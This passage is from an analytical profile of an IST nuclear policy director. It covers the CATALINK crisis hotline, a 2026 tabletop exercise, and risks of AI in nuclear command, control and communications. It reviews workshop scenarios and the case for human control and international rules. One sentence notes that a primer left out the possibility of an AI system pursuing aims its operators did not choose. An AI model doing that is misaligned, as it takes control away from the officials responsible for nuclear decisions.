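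The seriousness of this objection depends on why a leader might use nuclear weapons first. In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, Bunn (2026) writes that a leader might strike because an enemy attack seems imminent, to save the regime, to win an important victory, or to force a rival to give in. A hotline is most useful in the first case, because the rival may be able to show that no attack is coming. It is much less useful when a leader understands the situation and expects to gain from nuclear use.

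Even then, a hotline might help keep the war from escalating. A leader who has launched a limited strike and wants to stop there needs a way to tell the other side, and the other side needs a way to reply. This is one reason IST intends CATALINK to keep working after a nuclear launch. A few of the London participants thought hotlines worked best earlier, while a government was still deciding whether to go to war.

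Mishra, then deputy director of nuclear policy, presented CATALINK with Philip Reiner, IST's chief executive, at a United Nations meeting in New York held alongside preparatory talks for the 2026 NPT conference. IST's *Preventing and Managing Nuclear Crises in the 21st Century* (2025) dates the meeting to 30 April 2025, although IST's *2025 Annual Report* puts it in May in one place and April in another. Tensions between India and Pakistan were rising at the time, and Mishra used the two countries as an example. She noted that India had suspended its other confidence-building measures with Pakistan, but that their nuclear communications channel was still open. IST's *Live at the United Nations* (2025) quotes her as saying that such lines are "a crucial mechanism for maintaining dialogue".

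The example shows that rivals may keep a line open when they have cut most other ties. But India and Pakistan still fought for four days that May, and an open line does not prove that anyone used it to reduce tensions. Nikolai Sokov of the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation told the same meeting that existing links were not good enough to de-escalate a conventional war quickly. CSIS's *We Need More Off-Ramps for Nuclear Crises*, published during that crisis, recommended that states prepare crisis communications and outside mediation in advance.

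### The Geneva exercise

In November 2025 Mishra said in the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) newsletter that her team was designing a tabletop exercise on crisis communications for 2026. IST's nuclear policy team ran an exercise on this subject in Geneva on 18 February 2026, as part of a workshop for diplomats, policy experts and technologists. IST's account does not specify Mishra's role.

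The scenario involved four fictional nuclear-armed countries. Damage to undersea cables first cut internet and secure military communications, and other systems then failed over several turns. According to IST's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026), the players were increasingly unable to tell whether a rival was deceiving them or had broken equipment. They tried social media and public speeches, but did not know what to believe. Diplomats and other go-betweens could confirm that a message was genuine, but this took time the players might not have.

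These findings are preliminary, and they support having a backup line more than they support CATALINK in particular. The organisers built the scenario around failing communications, so it was likely to show that losing them is dangerous. A better test would give CATALINK to one group and not to another, then compare their decisions. It would also let some players ignore incoming messages. David Helvey, a former Pentagon official, warned at the workshop that even the most resilient military line fails if one side hesitates to respond. In his view, hotlines also depend on trust built beforehand and on people with the authority to speak for their governments.

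In May 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) was still developing CATALINK's design and looking for more governments to support it, although an article on the European Leadership Network website had called it ready for nuclear-armed states to evaluate. IST announced in January 2025 that Swiss and German backing would continue through 2027. *Lost Signals*, by Mishra's colleague Catherine Murphy, which IST published in November 2026, recommends political and technical ways to protect existing hotlines from the threat posed by new technologies.

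## Artificial intelligence in nuclear command and control

Leaders rely on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) systems to work out what is happening before they can make good use of a hotline. In November 2024, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) announced a project on how AI might affect these systems, with funding from Longview Philanthropy. Mishra helped design the project's first workshop, held in April 2025, and co-wrote two primers for participants, which IST published that July and September.

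### Where AI could enter

American nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of more than 200 systems, many left over from the Cold War. In *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) concentrate on three of its functions: strategic warning, decision support and adaptive targeting. Mishra said in an interview that these functions were likely to incorporate the most AI and create the most risk.

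Strategic warning means detecting a possible attack. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket launch, ground radars track objects in flight, and aircraft fill gaps in coverage. Computers compare the readings with preset thresholds. In the United States, an alert goes out only if at least two independent sensor systems detect the threat, and officers at a command centre then check it against other sources. AI could combine the readings faster and distinguish warheads from decoys more reliably, which should reduce false alarms.

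The most dangerous error here is a false positive, a sign of an attack that is not happening. For example, a model that has learned to treat a certain pattern of heat and movement as a launch could raise a false alarm when a rival's military exercise produces the same pattern. A president who believes missiles are coming may order a counterattack before they land. The two-sensor rule guards against this only if the two readings are independent. If one AI model interprets both the satellite and the radar data, a single flaw could produce both confirmations. Saltini and colleagues describe the rule and the use of AI to merge data, but not how merging the data might weaken the rule.

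Decision-support software turns warnings into information that a president can act on. It calculates where each missile is heading and when it will arrive, helps analysts judge whether the alarm is genuine, and sets out possible responses. Once the president decides, other software composes the coded order. Future versions might use AI to simulate the results of each option and recommend one. If the software underestimates the chance of a false alarm or omits the option of waiting, a president with only minutes to decide may not notice.

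Adaptive targeting updates the list of targets as a crisis or war develops. AI could search satellite and drone images for missile launchers that have moved, rank the targets and suggest which weapon to use. Officers would still review the changes. A mistake could put a nuclear launcher on a list of conventional targets, and the enemy could then see a strike on it as the start of a nuclear war. Accurate targeting could also be dangerous, because a country that can no longer hide its mobile missiles has a reason to fire them early, just as it would if a rival could track its submarines.

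The three functions are linked, so a false warning can distort the advice a president receives and then the target list. The risks also differ between countries. China can add new technology more easily because it has less old equipment to work around. India and Pakistan have less infrastructure and keep their command centres close to their political capitals, so the loss of one site could do more damage. In her 2017 article, Mishra raised such doubts only about Pakistan's command.

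Much of the primer is inference, as it acknowledges, because governments keep the details secret. Some of its inferences are better supported than others. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which commands American nuclear forces, told Congress in March 2025 that AI was "central" to modernising NC3, which is direct evidence of what the military wants. The primer also treats OpenAI's and Anthropic's work with American nuclear laboratories as a sign that advanced AI is probably entering NC3 already. This evidence is weaker, because those partnerships cover research and model testing, and the laboratories do not run the warning system.

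### Narrow AI and agents

In the second primer, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write that NC3 has so far used narrow AI, which is built for one bounded task and cannot apply what it learns to another. One example is software that recognises a missile launch in sensor data and passes the finding to a human operator. Another is Pathfinder, a system at the North American air defence command that combines data from more than 300 sensors.

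An AI agent can plan and take a series of actions towards a goal, and in a multi-agent system several agents divide the work. A narrow tool might spot a missile launcher in a satellite photograph. A group of agents might then request more images, compare them with intercepted messages and draft three possible responses. The officer in charge would see the result of many steps and might struggle to find the one that went wrong. Mishra and Reiner expect that within four to five years military systems will be able to produce and compare plans in seconds, with people still overseeing the critical decisions.

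The distinction is useful, but narrow AI is not necessarily predictable. Military planners have preferred software that always gives the same answer to the same input and whose reasoning they can check. Mishra and Reiner also count deep learning as narrow AI, though it uses many-layered neural networks whose own designers may be unable to explain a particular answer. A network that only detects launches could still fail in ways nobody expected.

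The primer lists five things that could slow or limit military AI:

- it is hard to make systems that resist deliberate deception and keep working when communications fail
- armed forces are slow to change their doctrine and training
- new legal and ethical rules may take time to develop and restrict what the military can use
- there is much less military data than commercial data to train on
- AI systems are attractive targets for hackers

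The shortage of data is especially serious for nuclear warning, because no country has ever detected a real nuclear missile attack. Engineers would have to train a model on tests, simulations and false alarms. Mishra and Reiner present the five points mainly as obstacles to progress, but most are also reasons not to hurry.

They left out artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks, and superintelligence, which would surpass them. They consider both possible and important for NC3, but wanted the workshop to focus on specialised systems. That was reasonable for a one-day event, but it fits poorly with the primer's own forecast of agents that reason across many kinds of data over long periods, which goes well beyond narrow AI. It also excluded the possibility of an AI system pursuing aims its operators did not choose. Malo Bourgon,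 who reviewed the primer, runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the dangers of very powerful AI.

### The April 2025 workshop

More than 60 people attended the workshop in Washington on 10 April 2025. According to IST's *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025), they included serving officers and officials, as well as staff from Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Palantir, and heard opening remarks by the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio and by Robert Kehler, a former head of STRATCOM.

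The participants discussed four imagined futures that Mishra, Reiner and IST adviser Doug Randall wrote for IST's *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025). The futures differ in how far AI is integrated into NC3 and in what international rules exist.

| Future | AI in NC3 | International rules | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Stability Zone | Widespread | Most nuclear-armed states accept common limits | Leaders rely too much on AI when time is short |
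| AI Arms Race | Widespread and growing fast | None | Errors escalate before people can step in |
| Human-Controlled Stability | Support tasks only, such as maintenance | Declarations and reporting | AI creeps into other tasks unnoticed |
| Asymmetric Instability | Cautious in some states, reckless in others | No enforceable rules | Cautious states feel pressure to catch up |

For each future, the participants worked out which decisions before 2030 might lead to it and what safeguards would help. The organisers asked them not to "fight the scenario". The exercise could therefore expose weaknesses in each future, but it could not show which was most likely.

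In the fourth future, the United States and China hold back while Russia, Pakistan and North Korea adopt AI with few checks. IST warns readers not to treat this fictional scenario as fact.

IST published three conclusions from the workshop in *AI and NC3 Initiative Enters Phase 2* (2025). The first is that strategic stability depends on human control, transparency and shared definitions. The second is that policymakers, soldiers and engineers urgently need war games that test AI decision tools under pressure. The third is that nobody has a credible way to certify AI for military systems, let alone for NC3. The third is the most specific and gives engineers a problem to work on. Transparency will be harder to achieve, because a government that explains how its warning software works may also help an enemy fool it.

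### Mishra's "race to the bottom" argument

In the July 2025 interview with the Institute for Security and Technology, Mishra based her main worry on the claim that AI is already part of NC3, where it helps detect threats and find unusual patterns in intelligence. This claim is well supported for narrow AI. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) also describes existing early-warning systems as semi-automated. There is much less evidence that newer systems have entered NC3. After the April workshop, Reiner said that NC3 operators were reluctant to adopt powerful new tools because they did not trust the tools or the data.

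She then argues that more nuclear-armed states will want AI as they see its military advantages. American policy has moved in this direction. The 2018 review of nuclear policy did not mention AI directly, but STRATCOM's 2025 statement to Congress had a section on it. Governments also want to be sure their weapons never go off by mistake, however. A faulty warning system could draw its owner into a nuclear war, which gives even a selfish government a reason to be careful.

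Her next premise is that states know little about how their rivals are adopting AI. This is hard to dispute, since the July primer relies on guesswork for much of what the United States itself is doing. She adds that there are no international standards for using AI safely in NC3, and that the United States, China and Russia have not agreed on how to test the algorithms.

From this she concludes that states risk a "race to the bottom", adding AI faster than they can make it safe. The argument holds only if governments also believe that falling behind is riskier than using unreliable software. A government that fears a disarming first strike might well believe this, because faster warning could save its weapons. Secrecy would add to the pressure, since a government that cannot see what precautions its rival takes may assume it takes none. The pressure is much weaker for uses such as maintenance.

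#### Human control and international rules

The American rule on keeping a human in the loop partly addresses this worry. Mishra and Reiner report that STRATCOM applies it to every action critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the rule to the warnings and advice that come before a launch order. But STRATCOM's statement of the rule does not define "critical", and nobody could personally check the data from hundreds of sensors during an attack. The rule therefore prohibits a machine from launching missiles by itself but does much less to protect a president from being misled by one.

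In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In December 2025, five months after Mishra's interview, the United Nations General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in NC3. Both steps show that governments take the problem seriously, but the resolution is not binding, and neither step creates the agreed tests that Mishra wants.

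Further progress is uncertain. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that governments may find it easier to agree on AI in nuclear systems than on other AI or nuclear questions. However, the Irregular Warfare Center's *The Algorithm and the Bomb* finds that current US AI policy does not address nuclear command. If Perry World House is right, governments can still fix the lack of standards, and a race is not inevitable.

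Other specialists see benefits as well as dangers. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS, 2026) reports that experts it convened identified useful roles for AI in NC3 and many ways for policy to reduce the risks. Ankit Panda and Austin Long, who wrote background papers for that meeting, also hold posts in IST's project, so the two groups' views are not entirely independent.

### Dangers outside NC3

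Mishra's colleague Catherine Murphy noted in a November 2025 discussion published by the Institute for Security and Technology that many experts now expect nuclear use to follow a conventional war. If they are right, AI in conventional weapons could matter more than AI in NC3. If AI helped two countries find and destroy each other's ships much faster in a war over Taiwan, their leaders might face a nuclear decision within days, even if every warning system worked perfectly. Mishra and Reiner point out that Israel and Ukraine already use AI in war.

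People can also create nuclear danger without software. In the same discussion, Sahil Shah of IST criticised President Trump's October 2025 instruction to start testing nuclear weapons. It was unclear whether Trump meant missile tests or nuclear explosions, and Shah warned that foreign governments often assume the worst. In *Folly, Persuasion, and Deceit*, Calabria (2026) also treats human judgement as central to the AI problem and warns of a "crisis of overconfidence".

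These are good reasons to look beyond NC3, but not to ignore it. Mistakes in NC3 can reach a president within minutes, and there may be no time to correct them. Conventional and nuclear systems are also hard to separate, because most American NC3 systems serve both kinds of forces. Rules that covered only the final nuclear decision would miss the conventional sensors and targeting tools that help shape it.

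### Current role and projects

Mishra became IST's Director of Nuclear Policy around mid-2025. IST called her both Deputy Director and Director in a July 2025 interview, and only Director by November. According to her IST biography, her work on nuclear weapons and AI won her a 2025 fellowship in the International Strategy Forum, a Schmidt Futures programme.

#### The AI and NC3 initiative

In December 2025 Reiner announced that Mishra would lead the second phase of IST's work on AI and NC3. This phase has an executive committee and four working groups, which study competition between states, views from different countries, the technology, and rules for its use. IST's *Meet the Executive Committee Members, Working Group Co-Chairs, and Working Group Experts* (2026) reports that 83 people attended a full meeting in Washington on 11 May 2026. The groups planned to give their final recommendations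 to governments and AI companies by late 2026.

It is less clear who runs the initiative now. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) says that Brandon Cortino, a Russia analyst and senior associate at IST, leads the AI-NC3 project. Cortino also wrote about the nuclear team's visit to a STRATCOM symposium that summer, where the team discussed early findings. In August 2026, however, Mishra's biography still said that she led IST's work on AI and nuclear weapons. Cortino may manage the project while Mishra oversees it as director, or Mishra may have handed it over.

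#### The Accelerator

The Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator teaches nuclear policy professionals how AI systems work. IST launched it in February 2026 with a $400,000 grant from Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation. Shah leads it, according to *IST Launches the Andrew Carnegie AI–Nuclear Policy Accelerator* (2026). Mishra said at the launch that she hoped the accelerator would connect the "often siloed worlds" of nuclear and AI policy.

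IST chose 26 members from more than 100 applicants. IST's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026) lists American military officers, officials from NATO and the United Nations, and scientists from nuclear laboratories among the members. In July 2026 they spent five days in the San Francisco Bay Area learning about AI and national security, and Mishra later described how the team had planned the week. Applications for the 2027 group are open until 8 January 2027.

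The programme could help officials ask better questions about the software they are buying. It will do less to reduce the secrecy between rivals that worries Mishra, because IST gave preference in the first year to applicants from the United States and its allies and partners. IST hopes to recruit from more countries later.

#### The Perry-Shultz Center

In September 2026 IST opened the Perry-Shultz Center for Technology & Strategic Stability, named after the former American cabinet secretaries William Perry and George Shultz. Steven M. Kelly, who previously worked at the National Security Council and the FBI, leads it. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) announced that the center would build on the AI and NC3 initiative and CATALINK. IST's *Strategic Stability and Emerging Technologies* (2026) lists the Accelerator among the center's projects. Mishra's main projects therefore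 belong to the center, although the launch announcement does not mention her.
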